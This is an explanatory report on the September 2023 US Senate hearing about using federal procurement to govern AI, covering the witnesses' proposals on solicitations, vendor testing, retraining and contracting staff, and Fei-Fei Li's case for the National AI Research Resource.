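# The September 2023 Senate hearing on governing AI through federal procurement

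## The hearing, its participants and how the government buys AI

Procurement, or acquisition, is the process by which government agencies define a need, choose a supplier, sign a contract and check what the supplier delivers. On 14 September 2023 the US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which oversees federal agencies, held a hearing on whether that process could also be used to govern artificial intelligence. A government that buys AI from private companies can attach conditions to the purchase, on testing or privacy, for instance. The hope was that companies would then meet those conditions for all their customers. The official transcript is the committee's *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024), numbered S. Hrg. 118-135.

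The session ran for two hours in the Dirksen Senate Office Building. Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who then chaired the committee, had called it as the third in a series. The first hearing, in March, covered the opportunities and risks of AI in general, with witnesses from the Center for Democracy and Technology (an advocacy group), Brown University and the research organisation RAND (U.S. Senate, 2023). The second, in May, covered the government's own use of AI. It coincided with a Judiciary Committee hearing featuring Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which Sawlani noted drew most of the attention.

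Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, hosted a closed-door forum on AI for senators the day before Peters's hearing, and Axios (2023) counted four AI hearings that week. The House held an AI hearing on the same day as Peters's, with testimony from the White House science director and senior technology officials from the Defense and Homeland Security departments (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023). At Peters's hearing, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said he hoped the people who had spoken privately at Schumer's forum would come back and testify in public, under oath.

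### The witnesses

Four of the five witnesses had built, studied, sold or bought AI. The fifth was a journalist who came to warn about the government itself.

Rayid Ghani, a professor of machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, had spent a decade working with federal, state and local agencies on AI for health, criminal justice, education and other services. In his written statement, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*, Ghani (2023) argued that policymakers had neglected the purchasing stage, where better decisions could prevent costly harms later.

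Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, created ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that helped bring about modern image recognition. She had been chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, and she co-directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. In *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*, Li (2023) supported conditions on federal purchases but also asked for public investment in compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models.

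Devaki Raj spoke from the perspective of a vendor, a company that sells AI to the government. She co-founded CrowdAI, a start-up whose software analyses images, and ran it until the defence company Saab bought it. CrowdAI's work included mapping wildfires from drone footage for the California Air National Guard.

William Roberts had worked in federal procurement for 15 years and had led acquisition at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Department office charged with bringing AI into military use. By the time of the hearing, he was director of emerging technologies at ASI Government, a private firm. In *Written Testimony*, Roberts (2023) described himself as slow to adopt new technology. He still read a newspaper, and he and his wife had only that year trusted a robot vacuum cleaner enough to buy one.

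Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who was the committee's ranking member (its senior minority-party senator), introduced Michael Shellenberger. Shellenberger had founded the publication Public and was one of the journalists Elon Musk had allowed to examine the "Twitter Files", internal company records that included contacts with government officials about users' posts. In *AI For The People*, Shellenberger (2023) argued that internet users should control the AI that filters what they read. Paul's opening statement was mostly about the danger of officials using AI to police speech, with little about purchasing rules.

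The committee also added three written statements to the record, from Tim Cooke, the owner and chief executive of ASI Government, Roberts's employer; Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models; and Anjana Susarla, a professor of responsible AI at Michigan State University. None of the large AI developers had a witness at the hearing, which matters because much of Peters's argument depends on how such companies would respond.

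### Peters's argument

Peters (2023), in *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery*, began with examples of how agencies were already using AI. The Department of Homeland Security was using it to analyse surveys of its employees, and the Federal Aviation Administration was using it to update the weather models that help planes land. Peters said that more than half of the AI tools in federal use came from commercial vendors. He gave no source for this figure, though Ghani also told the committee that agencies do not build many of their systems themselves.

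Peters also said that companies had no standard way to evaluate an AI system for "risk, trustworthiness, and responsibility", so an agency had no common basis for comparing two products. He concluded that if the government wrote its own standards into its purchases, it could shape how companies develop and deploy AI "across the private sector more broadly". Four months later, he called the procurement process "a very effective way for us to think about AI regulation" (Nextgov/FCW, *Improving government capacity is key for AI deployment, experts tell Congress*, 2024). Outside Congress, *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024) set out purchasing policies meant to support responsible use of AI.

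The last step, from federal purchases to everyone else's products, depends on the vendor's costs and profit. A company has a reason to build a federal requirement into its common product only if doing so costs less than making a separate version for the government, and less than the profit that federal sales bring in before either cost. The cost of changing the common product includes losing any customers who dislike the change. If a separate version costs less than both that change and the federal profit, the government gets its own edition and other customers notice nothing. If both options cost more than the federal profit, the company stops selling to the government.

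Roberts told senators that the federal government is "the largest buyer in the world", but that refers to everything it buys, not just AI. NAIAC's *Provide Authority and Resources to Promote Responsible Procurement Innovation for AI* (2024), a recommendation from the National AI Advisory Committee, cites a study that put federal spending on AI at $3.3 billion in fiscal 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, puts corporate investment in AI at more than $250 billion in 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable, because they cover different years and one measures purchases while the other measures investment. Still, they make it unlikely that a large developer with millions of private customers depends on federal contracts the way a small specialist might. Raj wrote of awards that took most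 of a year to arrive, "a lifetime for a small business".

Roberts, writing from the buyer's perspective, warned that most companies would grow wary of working with the government if its terms were too restrictive. But at least one very large vendor, Microsoft, seemed willing to accept conditions. Two days before the hearing, its president, Brad Smith, urged Congress to make contractors "self-attest", or vouch for themselves, as a condition of bidding, according to Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023).

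The cost of a second version is harder to judge. Companies usually sell ordinary software as a single product, because copying it costs little and maintaining two versions is expensive. But Raj (2023), in *Written Testimony*, explained that AI for government missions often cannot stay a single product. A model trained on public images has not been trained on the output of a military drone's sensor, so it is unreliable on that output until someone retrains it on government data. The more retraining it needs, the less it resembles what the company sells to everybody else. This suggests that some government requirements would reach the company's other customers much more readily than others. A demand for accuracy on drone footage would affect only the retrained version. A demand for records of how the company trained and tested the underlying model has a better chance of reaching other customers,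 because the company builds that model once and sells it many times.

### From a need to a working system

GAO divides federal contracting into the work before an award, the award itself and everything after it. One system described in Ghani's written statement, which matches unemployed people with training programmes, is a useful example for seeing where in these phases such a requirement could go.

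The agency first has to define the need. In this case it wants more people back in work, and it has to decide whether AI would help at all and which people the system must serve well. Officials then plan the purchase and write a solicitation, a document describing what the agency wants and how it will judge companies' offers. This order sometimes breaks down, and an agency that starts from a vendor's demonstration lets the vendor partly define the need. GAO found cases in which companies brought AI capabilities to agencies that had set no specific requirements for AI, and Peters complained that sales pitches and demonstrations were inundating federal offices.

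Companies answer the solicitation with proposals. Officials compare them, may negotiate over price and other terms, and choose a winner. A company without evidence of fair results across different groups of jobseekers can lose at this stage if the solicitation made that evidence part of the scoring. Otherwise, the agency has much less basis for counting the lack of evidence against the company.

The next step is the contract. A contracting officer, the federal official with legal authority to sign and manage it, usually works under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for most purchases by federal executive agencies. The FAR allows several types of contract. A fixed-price contract sets the sum in advance, a cost-reimbursement contract pays the vendor's allowable expenses, and an indefinite-delivery contract lets agencies place orders over time without settling the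 full quantity at the start. Some agencies can also use agreements outside the FAR, and GAO found that they used these to develop more advanced AI. The contract also settles who owns the data and the trained model, which can determine whether another company may take over the system later.

The vendor then delivers the system, and the agency tests it against the contract before relying on it. The agency could try the job-matching system on past cases and then on a limited number of live ones. For many goods, the buyer's main work would end about there, but agencies have to monitor an AI system's results for as long as the contract runs because a model's performance can degrade as the world changes. A system that learned from one labour market, for example, may give poor advice in the next. Some agencies now buy AI as an ongoing service instead of a finished product. The government can set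 or check a standard in each phase, but a requirement that first appears after the award comes late because the vendor has already agreed to a price and a scope of work without it.

### A contract term and a regulation

Even when a regulation and a federal contract state a requirement in the same words, the regulation binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agree, while the contract binds only the government and the company that signed it. A company that dislikes a term can decline to bid. Roberts, who came to love contract law as a student, described an agreement as a law that two people can write for themselves on a napkin and that courts will more or less uphold.

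Enforcement also differs. A regulator can investigate and fine a company. A contracting officer, acting for a buyer, can refuse to accept the work, withhold payment, end the contract, or record poor performance that may count against the vendor next time. These remedies can hurt a vendor, but they depend on the agency noticing the breach and being prepared to go without the product. A jobseeker whom the system treats unfairly is not a party to the contract and usually cannot enforce it. Although the FAR is itself a regulation, it governs how agencies buy and reaches companies mainly through the clauses agencies put in their contracts.

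The PREPARED for AI Act, a later Peters bill, would have required risk-related terms in federal AI contracts. In its report on the bill, *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-Wide Deployment (PREPARED)* (2024), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee concluded that the bill had no regulatory impact and agreed with the Congressional Budget Office that it imposed no mandate on the private sector.

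At the hearing, Blumenthal described a regulatory alternative that he had drawn up with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Under their framework, a new oversight body would license new AI models and require testing. The framework would cover companies that never sold anything to the government, but it needed a new law, while agencies already had the power to write contracts. Li wrote that procurement could set norms more immediately and directly than any regulation that "may or may not come from this Congress". But procurement has a narrower reach, so its effect beyond government depends on whether vendors extend federal terms to their other customers.

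### The laws and bills already on the table

Before the hearing, Peters had sponsored one law and three bills on the government's use of AI. The AI Training Act of 2022 requires training in AI's capabilities and risks for the officials who buy it. The AI Leadership Training Act would extend such training to federal managers and supervisors. The AI LEAD Act would give every agency a chief AI officer. The Transparent Automated Governance Act would require agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Blumenthal announced that he would co-sponsor it.

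The idea of an AI officer in each agency drew the sharpest response. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, compared it to appointing a screwdriver representative, whose job would be to find more uses for screwdrivers. He preferred to have AI specialists among an agency's existing technology staff. Li answered that AI spans too many fields for basic knowledge of it to be one person's responsibility. As the senators and witnesses described them, all four measures concerned the government's own staff and conduct, which left open what a contracting officer should demand of a vendor.

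## How the witnesses proposed to build standards into a purchase

The witnesses suggested many things a contracting officer should demand of a vendor, covering a purchase from the first planning meeting to years after delivery.

### Before the solicitation

Ghani said agencies often shop for AI before working out what problem they want to solve, whether AI should be part of the solution, or what the people it will affect think. He wanted agencies to write down the outcome they want before turning it into technical requirements for a vendor. For the system that matches unemployed people with training programmes, the outcome would be getting more of them into work without carrying over existing gaps between groups.

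The agency would also have to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Ghani's example was a system that recommends whether to grant loans. It can reject someone who would have repaid, or approve someone who then defaults. Human loan officers already weigh these mistakes against each other, but they do so implicitly, and their judgements differ. A developer has to express the trade-off in actual figures for the software to use.

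Those figures can change who gets a loan. Suppose, for example, that a default costs four times as much as turning away a good borrower. If an applicant's chance of default is p, lending has an expected cost of 4p and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − p, so lending is cheaper only when p is below 20 percent. If both mistakes cost the same, the cutoff rises to 50 percent. An applicant with a 30 percent chance of default would therefore get the loan if the costs were equal but not if a default cost four times as much, even though the model's prediction is the same.

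Ghani wanted agencies to consider these costs for people of different races, genders, incomes and levels of education as well. This might matter because, as Li pointed out, credit-scoring tools are less accurate for low-income minority groups, whose credit histories contain less data. Ghani said the developer currently makes such choices by default in most cases. He wanted policymakers and the affected community to take part, but he didn't say who should decide when they disagree.

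### In the solicitation

Ghani proposed common templates for AI solicitations, which did not exist at the time. A vendor would have to explain what it designed the system to optimise for, what tests it ran, which people the system works for and which it doesn't, and how performance changed during trials. It would also have to list the risks, with a plan for each, and show how it would help someone challenge a decision. The templates would also cover the agency's own evaluation, including how to compare the system with existing human decisions. Some agencies might have to start collecting data on race, gender or income to check for equal outcomes, which is in tension with the witnesses' concern for privacy.

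Ghani admitted that common templates might seem to contradict his advice to buy AI for specific uses, but he said agencies can ask the same questions and expect different answers. When Peters asked how far requirements could be the same across government, Ghani estimated, without offering a count, that about 80 percent could be standard and 20 percent would need tailoring. The standard part covers matters such as how the vendor built and validated the system and whether it can exchange data with other systems. The tailored part covers the values the system should serve, such as whether a service exists mainly to improve lives or to save money, so most of the political disagreement probably falls there.

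Li's list of disclosures overlaps with Ghani's templates. She wanted vendors to report how their systems work, how they designed, collected and annotated their datasets, what risks the systems pose, and how they would ensure that officials could evaluate their models against federal standards. The last item depends on such standards existing, and Ghani told senators that there were none for most of what he wanted to check.

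The lack of common terms was still a problem for agencies years later. For its 2026 review, GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. Officials said they had needed to work out how to buy AI on their own, and they wanted contract terms that had already been vetted. Officials on Maven, a military programme that uses AI to pick out possible targets in images for people to assess, said their early contracts lacked clear requirements, so they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables. They later added performance requirements. GAO's sample was too small to represent the whole government, but the findings support Ghani's case for templates.

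The solicitation also has to deal with ownership, which Lankford called a particular difficulty with AI. Roberts advised treating the data, the trained model and the computing infrastructure separately. If the government demands rights to the wrong parts, good companies stay away, and if it gives up the wrong parts, it may be stuck with one vendor. Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) officials told GAO, for example, that they couldn't share results from a system for assessing disaster damage with state and federal partners because FEMA hadn't obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract.

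### Choosing a vendor

Roberts thought an agency could press a vendor hardest on responsible use by making it a criterion both in choosing the winner and in the tests that follow. An agency buying medical software, for instance, could favour the bidder with the better plan for protecting patient records and later test whether the product protects them.

At the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, Roberts's team asked companies for a quality control plan explaining how they would follow the Defense Department's five principles for responsible AI. This usually led to a continuing discussion because both sides were new to the subject. The team also brought testers, ethics specialists and the eventual users into the planning together, where previously each group had waited its turn. Roberts said most projects carried little risk of irresponsible use, and the team took particular care with those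 involving health or warfighting.

Roberts warned that if both sides settle for ambiguous wording, the vendor's responsibility becomes meaningless. He thought terms strict enough to scare companies off were perhaps worse. Asking companies for their own plans makes them less likely to stay away, but it also lets each company partly write the standard by which the agency will judge it.

Lankford said he had yet to hear a good definition of responsible use and asked the witnesses for a concise one. When nobody answered at first, Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat who was briefly chairing, urged them to try even if they later changed their minds. Raj said everyone should benefit equally from an AI system. Li said no single definition would work, because a responsible drug is different from a responsible financial product. She wanted regulators, companies and consumers to develop definitions for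 each field, starting from constitutional values.

A contracting officer couldn't reject a product based on either answer, but Li's at least suggests where a usable contract term might come from. For example, experts in cancer screening could agree on how many tumours a scanning tool may miss, and an agency could put that number in a contract.

The term "safety" was similarly broad. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked Li how purchasing policy could ensure that AI is safe, and Li talked about privacy, bias and trustworthiness at each step from gathering data to using the finished system. For most of the hearing, safety meant roughly this, along with whether a system worked reliably. In her written statement, Li set aside what she called "wild claims" that AI would fix all of humanity's problems or that it would end the world through a biological or nuclear catastrophe. The proposals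 reflect this view. Under them, a system would mostly be checked against the job an agency bought it for, so a dangerous ability unrelated to that job could escape notice.

### Testing the product

Raj, whose own company was a vendor, wrote that vendors often promise what their software might do one day because they risk only losing the contract, while the government bears the risk that the product fails. She added that anyone can download a trained model and claim to be an AI expert. She wanted agencies to prepare their own data in advance and test models on it, both during the competition and after delivery. Preparing the data early might also save time, since waiting for government data had often been the longest delay in her company's contracts.

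CrowdAI's work showed how a test result can mislead. The company built a model to find remote airstrips that drug traffickers used in South America. The model looked for long, straight dirt strips cleared of vegetation, and Raj told senators that it found 100 percent of the airstrips. But it also flagged so many dirt roads that it was much less useful to intelligence analysts.

Two standard measures describe the difference. Recall is the share of real airstrips that the model finds, and precision is the share of flagged sites that really are airstrips. Raj gave no counts, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a region has 20 airstrips and the model flags 400 sites, including all 20. Its recall is 100 percent (20 out of 20), but its precision is 5 percent (20 out of 400). If an analyst needs 15 minutes to check each site, checking them all takes 100 hours, including 95 hours on sites that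 aren't airstrips.

A stricter setting might flag only 40 sites, 16 of them real airstrips. Precision rises to 40 percent and checking takes ten hours, but recall falls to 80 percent because the model misses four airstrips. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed airstrip is than a wasted check, so the agency faces the same kind of choice as in Ghani's loan example. CrowdAI's original model would have met a contract that required only high recall.

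Raj recommended qualitative checks alongside scores, with someone looking at sample results and asking whether they help with the mission. A precision score would have revealed that the airstrip model had a problem, but someone would have had to look at the images to see that it was mistaking roads for airstrips.

Hassan asked whether one central body could do some of this work for all agencies. Her model was FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, through which the General Services Administration evaluates cloud computing providers and their products for use across the government. Roberts thought a similar programme for AI would help, though he said security requirements, including FedRAMP, had caused difficulties for his own projects.

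Central vetting works best for things that stay the same wherever an agency uses a product, such as how the vendor secures its servers. It can't establish that a model will find airstrips equally well in different landscapes. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards, told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI did not yet exist because the services were so varied and complex.

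### After the award

CrowdAI's wildfire-mapping project began in 2018. Its model performed very well in the forests of northern California, where the company had government data to train it on. Then the Air Force flew a drone with a different sensor over a suburban fire. The images and terrain differed from the training data, so CrowdAI had to retrain the model. The company had already built retraining into the contract, because arranging an extension during a disaster could have caused fatal delays. During the project, firefighters went from getting one map a day to getting updates every 30 minutes.

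Raj wanted contracting officers to include retraining in AI contracts generally. This would also bring vendors more work, but FEMA's experience suggests that it is needed. FEMA officials found that their damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They suggested improvements to the vendor but kept no record of them, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might never learn of the problem. On another purchase, FEMA saved time by using an existing contract but then discovered that it couldn't require the vendor to test the system after the award.

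But retraining can tie an agency more closely to its vendor. Ghani warned against unnecessarily long contracts and systems that cannot export their data. Roberts favored buying in short phases, measuring the results of each and stopping early if they were poor. The Department of Veterans Affairs similarly retired a system that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. It did so in January 2023, before the system went into full use, because the system didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost.

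Peters asked Ghani what audits agencies should require. Ghani wanted them to examine whether the system's values were the right ones, how the vendor had built the system to serve those values, how using it changed people's decisions, and what outcomes followed. He included people's decisions because in high-stakes cases AI usually advises a person. An accurate system may achieve little if officials ignore it, and an inaccurate one does more harm if they trust it too much.

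Contracts often set requirements that are much easier to measure than results. Many years earlier, Ghani had worked with police departments on systems meant to identify officers at risk of using unjustified force. The solicitations covered uptime and whether people could log in, but not whether the system reduced police shootings. A vendor could reasonably object to a contract that tied its payment to the number of shootings, because it controls whether its software runs but not what supervisors do after a warning. But the department could still track shootings and use the results when deciding whether to renew.

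Blumenthal asked about the people affected by AI decisions. His example was Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people eligible for Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. He said the insurers were using AI to help decide what to cover. He asked whether AI companies should be legally required to tell people when they are dealing with AI or when AI plays a part in decisions about them, and all five witnesses agreed that they should.

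Ghani said people also need a way to contest the decision. A bank that refuses a loan has to explain why. He wanted similar rules for AI and called procurement "the perfect vehicle" for imposing them. Procurement could work for systems agencies buy for themselves, but the insurers in Blumenthal's example choose their own software, so the government would have to reach them through a law or its agreements with them. Roberts added that disclosure terms would need enforcing, because after an award teams tend to focus on whether the tool works, and plans for responsible use can take "a backseat".

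### The people who do the buying

Roberts said that contracting officers were currently "set up for failure". He wanted mandatory training for the whole federal purchasing workforce in how AI works and its risks, how the AI market operates, and how to write AI contracts. He thought the AI Training Act covered only the technical part.

He also thought the government should put more effort into developing skilled buyers than into competing for programmers, since it buys AI rather than making it. GAO's review suggests that agencies need technical people as well. All five agencies it interviewed reported limited access to experts such as data scientists, and one team at Veterans Affairs struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because it lacked technical expertise.

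Ghani preferred training existing staff in each department to relying on a central technology team, which would have to learn every agency's work. He acknowledged that good courses, built around real problems and data, are expensive and hard to expand. His approach partly answers Lankford's worry that an AI officer in every agency would simply look for more uses for AI, because a benefits official trained in AI would still be responsible for delivering benefits. But it gives no one overall responsibility for AI, the role Peters's bill intended for those officers. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2023), in *Congress Discusses How To Govern The Acquisition of AI*, found general agreement at the hearing that federal staff needed training, but disagreement about who should be responsible for AI within agencies.

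Roberts also asked for civilian agencies to have more flexible contracting powers, especially other transactions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes these as legally binding contracts that are exempt from many federal procurement laws and regulations. The Defense Department uses them for research, prototypes and production that follows a successful prototype. Companies can submit a short paper or give a presentation instead of a formal proposal, and they don't have to follow the government's cost accounting standards. This makes it easier for firms that have never sold to the government to take part. Other transactions are also attractive because they can be faster. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that ordinary contracts can take two years to award.

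Roberts overstated the case when he told senators that civilian agencies lacked these powers. GAO counted 11 federal agencies with authority to use other transactions in *Federal Acquisitions* (2016), the first being NASA, which received it in 1958. The research organisation MITRE also lists the Federal Aviation Administration and the Coast Guard in *Agencies Authorized to Use OT's*. But many agencies did lack the authority, and the Department of Homeland Security's lapsed in October 2024.

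Other transactions also make it easier to leave standards out. FAR contracts ordinarily come with standard protections, but an official writing an other transaction has to decide which ones to include. Companies that lose the competition also have fewer ways to challenge the result. Roberts considered training more important than new powers and told senators that contracting tools "are useless if you do not know how to use them".

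## Li's case for public computing power and the dominance of a few companies

Roberts and Ghani wanted to train the officials who buy AI. Li agreed, and her institute at Stanford had already designed a course for the General Services Administration under the AI Training Act. But she thought the shortage of expertise began earlier, in universities that couldn't afford the computing power for leading research.

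### The argument and its figures

Li wrote that training the most advanced models takes so much compute and data that only a few companies can do it. Universities and government laboratories therefore fall behind and have less say in how the technology develops. Without public investment, the country also can't train enough people in AI, which leaves the government without staff who can write sensible rules or judge what vendors are selling. Li concluded that good procurement depends partly on public research. In her spoken statement, she called procurement "just one piece of the puzzle".

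Li gave figures only for her claim that universities and government laboratories had fallen behind. She wrote that "of the 32 significant industry breakthroughs" in AI in 2022, only three came from academia and none from government laboratories. She cited the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), an annual survey from Stanford HAI, the institute she co-directed. The survey took these figures from the research group Epoch AI.

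Li's sentence reads as if three of the 32 systems were academic, but those three were counted separately. Epoch listed 38 significant machine learning systems released in 2022, of which 32 came from industry, three from academia, two from research collectives and one from a collaboration between industry and academia. Academia's share was about 8 percent, not the 9 percent her wording implies, so the mistake barely affects her point.

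The figure of zero for government laboratories is harder to check because Epoch's survey has no category for them. Epoch sorted all 38 systems into other groups, so any system from a government laboratory would be counted in one of those. The counts also cover the whole world, although Li used them to describe an imbalance in the United States. American institutions contributed to 16 of the systems.

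Universities released most of the significant systems until 2014, and they briefly recovered some ground after the year Li cited. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counted 15 academic models for 2023, 51 from industry and 21 joint projects. But for 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 87 models from industry, five joint projects, two from other groups and only one from academia. Industry's share was about 92 percent, up from 84 percent in 2022. These comparisons are rough because Epoch chooses the models by hand, based on criteria such as leading performance or frequent citation, and keeps adding older ones.

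The counts don't show how much of the gap is due to computing power. Like Li, the 2023 survey attributed the gap to companies having more of the data, computing power and money that leading systems increasingly need. Higher salaries may also have drawn researchers into industry.

Li gave no evidence for the later steps of her argument. GAO later found that agencies had limited access to technical experts, which suggests she was right about the government's shortage of people. But federal pay or slow hiring could explain that shortage just as well as a lack of compute. Migration may matter too, since Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017. Even if universities trained many more specialists, companies might hire most of them.

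### The National AI Research Resource

Li's remedy was the CREATE AI Act, a bill that members of both parties had introduced in both chambers that summer. It would establish the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme to give researchers outside large companies access to compute, data and models. Li also wanted national laboratories to work on the hardest problems in AI, as part of a "moonshot" that she had urged on President Biden in June. Her university would be eligible to use the resource, so she had an institutional interest in the bill.

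The U.S. Senate's latest version, the *CREATE AI Act* (2026), would put the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, in charge. Researchers, teachers and students in the United States could apply if they belonged to a university, a nonprofit, a federal agency, a federally funded research centre, or a small business that had already received federal funding. They could get computing time, data, software, models, places to test systems and teaching materials. Some access would be free, as far as funds allowed, and NSF could charge certain users a cost-based fee. The bill gives no total cost, so the amount of computing power available would depend on later budgets and company donations.

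Federal agency employees could also apply to use the resource if they showed that their work required it. This might help procurement more directly than Li's argument suggests, because an agency's technical staff could use it to test a vendor's model without waiting for universities to train more specialists. But the bill keeps research as the resource's primary purpose, so testing models for purchase might not get priority.

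Congress has not passed the bill, but a pilot began under an executive order Biden signed in 2023, MeriTalk reported. NSF launched it in January 2024 with ten other agencies and nearly 25 companies and nonprofits. The public contribution included time on six national supercomputers, according to the Texas Advanced Computing Center's *NSF Selects TACC Supercomputers for National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024).

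The chipmaker Nvidia contributed $30 million, including $24 million of computing on its own platform, and Microsoft gave $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud service, FedScoop reported. OpenAI offered $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. NSF's *NAIRR Pilot* also lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Palantir among the donors. The organisers hoped to support up to 400 projects. By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800, as well as thousands of "innovators and students", according to NSF.

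The bill has moved more slowly. The House Science Committee approved it in September 2024, as Axios (2024) reported, but it did not become law before that Congress ended. Its sponsors reintroduced it in the House in March 2025 and in the Senate in April 2026. The committee approved it again in June 2026, by 29 votes to none. In September, LegiScan's *US HB2385* still listed that vote as the latest action. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the House bill, also included NAIRR in a draft AI framework that would override many state AI laws, according to Roll Call (2026). This could draw a popular research programme into the much more contentious argument over state regulation.

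NSF has started turning the pilot into a lasting service. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run NAIRR with the Texas centre. The award pays for coordination, a single online portal and user support, while other public centres and companies supply the computing. In August, NSF also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional hubs to give researchers more access to compute.

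NSF spends about $700 million a year on supporting AI researchers and building research infrastructure, according to the Association of American Universities' *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026). It might not be able to keep this up, because the White House requested only about $4 billion for NSF for 2027, compared with the $8.75 billion Congress gave it for 2026, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The request includes substantial cuts to AI programmes, according to the Association of American Universities. Congress largely ignored a similar request the year before.

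The White House asked for $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories, according to the newsletter *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. The money would do more for the government laboratories Li was worried about than for universities.

### Dependence and scale

All of these sums are small compared with private spending. NSF's $700 million is less than 0.3 percent of the corporate AI investment that GAO reported for 2024, which was at least $250 billion. Corporate investment pays for much more than compute, and the figures cover different years, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

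The amount available to each project is also modest. Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* reported that agencies were expected to provide tens of millions of dollars over two years and companies a similar amount. If the total were $100 million, for example, 800 projects would receive an average of $125,000 each. That could pay for a lot of academic work, but only a small part of the cost of training a model to rival the leading companies' best.

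Critics also worry that a resource running partly on large companies' clouds could make researchers more dependent on those companies. A student who learns on free Microsoft credits may write software that works best on Microsoft's cloud, and when the credits run out, the university has to pay for the cloud or rewrite the software. Donors can also influence what people study, as OpenAI did by reserving its credits for safety research. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for technology companies, among the bill's supporters, so the group's members presumably don't see NAIRR as much of a threat.

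The public supercomputers reduce this risk because researchers can use them without a commercial cloud account. The House committee also added an amendment in June to make NAIRR's resources interoperable, which should make it easier to move work between providers. But public machines still need chips, and Nvidia accounts for more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI.

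Supporters reply that public research doesn't have to match the companies' spending. Testing a model usually takes far less compute than training it, as do most academic studies and teaching. Ray Perrault, who helped lead the AI Index, was less sure that this would be enough. He told IEEE Spectrum (2023) that a big question was whether universities would get the means to build their own large models "rather than tinker with models from the outside."

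Some smaller models have done well. OLMo 3.1 Think, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, got results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several tests, although it has nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. Stanford HAI credited careful selection and cleaning of the training data. But this kind of work can still be expensive. NSF is providing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million for a project at the same institute to build open models for science. The $152 million total, about half of it from Nvidia, is more than the $100 million assumed above for the entire pilot.

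Specialised government tools can need much less data. CrowdAI released one for monitoring military airfields that could sometimes learn from a single image or a line drawing, Raj wrote. The company still needed a government partner to check its work, because it had taken the aircraft specifications from the internet and its staff were not experts on foreign militaries.

If supporters are right that testing takes little compute, NAIRR could be useful even on a small budget. But that would also weaken Li's argument, because a shortage of compute for the most advanced models probably isn't the main reason agencies struggle to judge what they buy. To test CrowdAI's airstrip detector, for instance, an agency mostly needed suitable images, a list of the real airstrips and some of an analyst's time.

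Secrecy can hinder outside researchers studying the most advanced models as much as a lack of compute does. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and Stanford HAI warned that this makes it harder for outsiders to check safety claims. A university could run millions of tests on such a model and still not know what data its developer had used. Li's proposed disclosure requirements would help with this more than extra compute would.

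### Small vendors

Raj was more concerned about which companies get to sell to the government. Raj told senators that when CrowdAI started working with federal agencies in 2017, it was one of a handful of Silicon Valley companies doing so. By 2023 its competitors included large technology companies and start-ups with enormous sums of venture capital. These companies can afford to wait for a contract, but a small firm has to keep paying its engineers. Some awards took most of a year even though an agency had already chosen the company and committed the money.

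One of the fastest ways for a start-up to avoid the wait is to become a subcontractor to a large company that already works for the agency. But the start-up then has to explain its ideas to a company that could use them itself. Raj described this as a risk that small firms take to stay in business.

Raj preferred the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which agencies pay small firms to develop new technology in phases. It protects the firm's intellectual property and lets an agency award some contracts without another competition. But she wrote that in recent years the number of winners had grown sharply, the awards had become smaller, and fewer projects had become "programs of record", which have a lasting place in an agency's plans and budget. She blamed this on agencies getting credit for how many awards they made instead of how many of the products they used. Raj gave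 no figures for these trends, and as a former vendor she had reasons to want easier contracts.

She proposed that contracts set out the steps from a trial to a lasting programme, as the Naval Air Warfare Center's contracts already did. A small firm would then know what it had to achieve to keep the work, although the agency would still need money for the next stage.

Raj also wanted common standards across government, so that agencies could buy from many businesses instead of going through a few large contractors. A small vendor could then prepare its evidence once and use it for several agencies. But strict standards can favour large companies. If the required tests and documents cost $50,000, for example, that is 5 percent of a $1 million contract but only 0.05 percent of a $100 million one.

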